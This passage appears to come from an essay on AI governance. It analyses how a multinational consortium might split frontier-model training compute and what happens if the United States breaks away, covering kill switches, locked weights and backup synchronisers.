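A consortium could therefore distribute its training at a tolerable cost, but the cheapest methods give every host a full copy of the model. They also let whoever runs the synchroniser decide which sites' changes enter the shared model. The founders would need a backup synchroniser in another country. Without one, the member hosting the only synchroniser could exclude the others without interfering with their chips.

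### Whether half the computing power is enough

If the United States broke with its partners, it would keep the data centres on its territory unless a kill switch disabled them. MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The American half would then amount to

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times, up to 0.5 × 10 = 5 times,

the computing power of the largest run that would have taken place without the project. Half is therefore ample for a country that wants to continue alone. To keep the host below the size of run it might have managed anyway, the founders would have to limit its share to a third in the first case and a tenth in the second. The United States would be unlikely to accept either.

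The other eight founders would have as much computing power in total as the United States, so they could match it only if all eight stayed together. If they divided their share evenly, each would have a sixteenth of the project's total, or between 0.19 and 0.63 times the size of the largest run without the project.

Locking the weights would not prevent the United States from training a replacement. The developer's staff would already know which methods had worked, and the American half could repeat a 100-day run in about 200 days if it had the data and code. The allies could still use that delay to cut off chip-making equipment or negotiate, and MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during rapid AI progress could be hugely valuable. But there would be no delay if an American operator had kept a copy of the weights from training or serving.

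A kill switch that destroyed the American chips would set the United States back further, though not permanently. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The government might not have to wait that long, because it could requisition the computers that American companies use to serve customers. The plan divides only the project's own data centres and does not limit those computers.

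The allies' half would still be worth having because it would make them much harder to shut out. Eurodif's smaller members had no second plant, but these founders could keep running the shared model if six of them agreed to decrypt it, or if their sites already held copies. However, the two sides would then be competing to build the next model, and the project would have lost the monopoly that was supposed to let it slow down.
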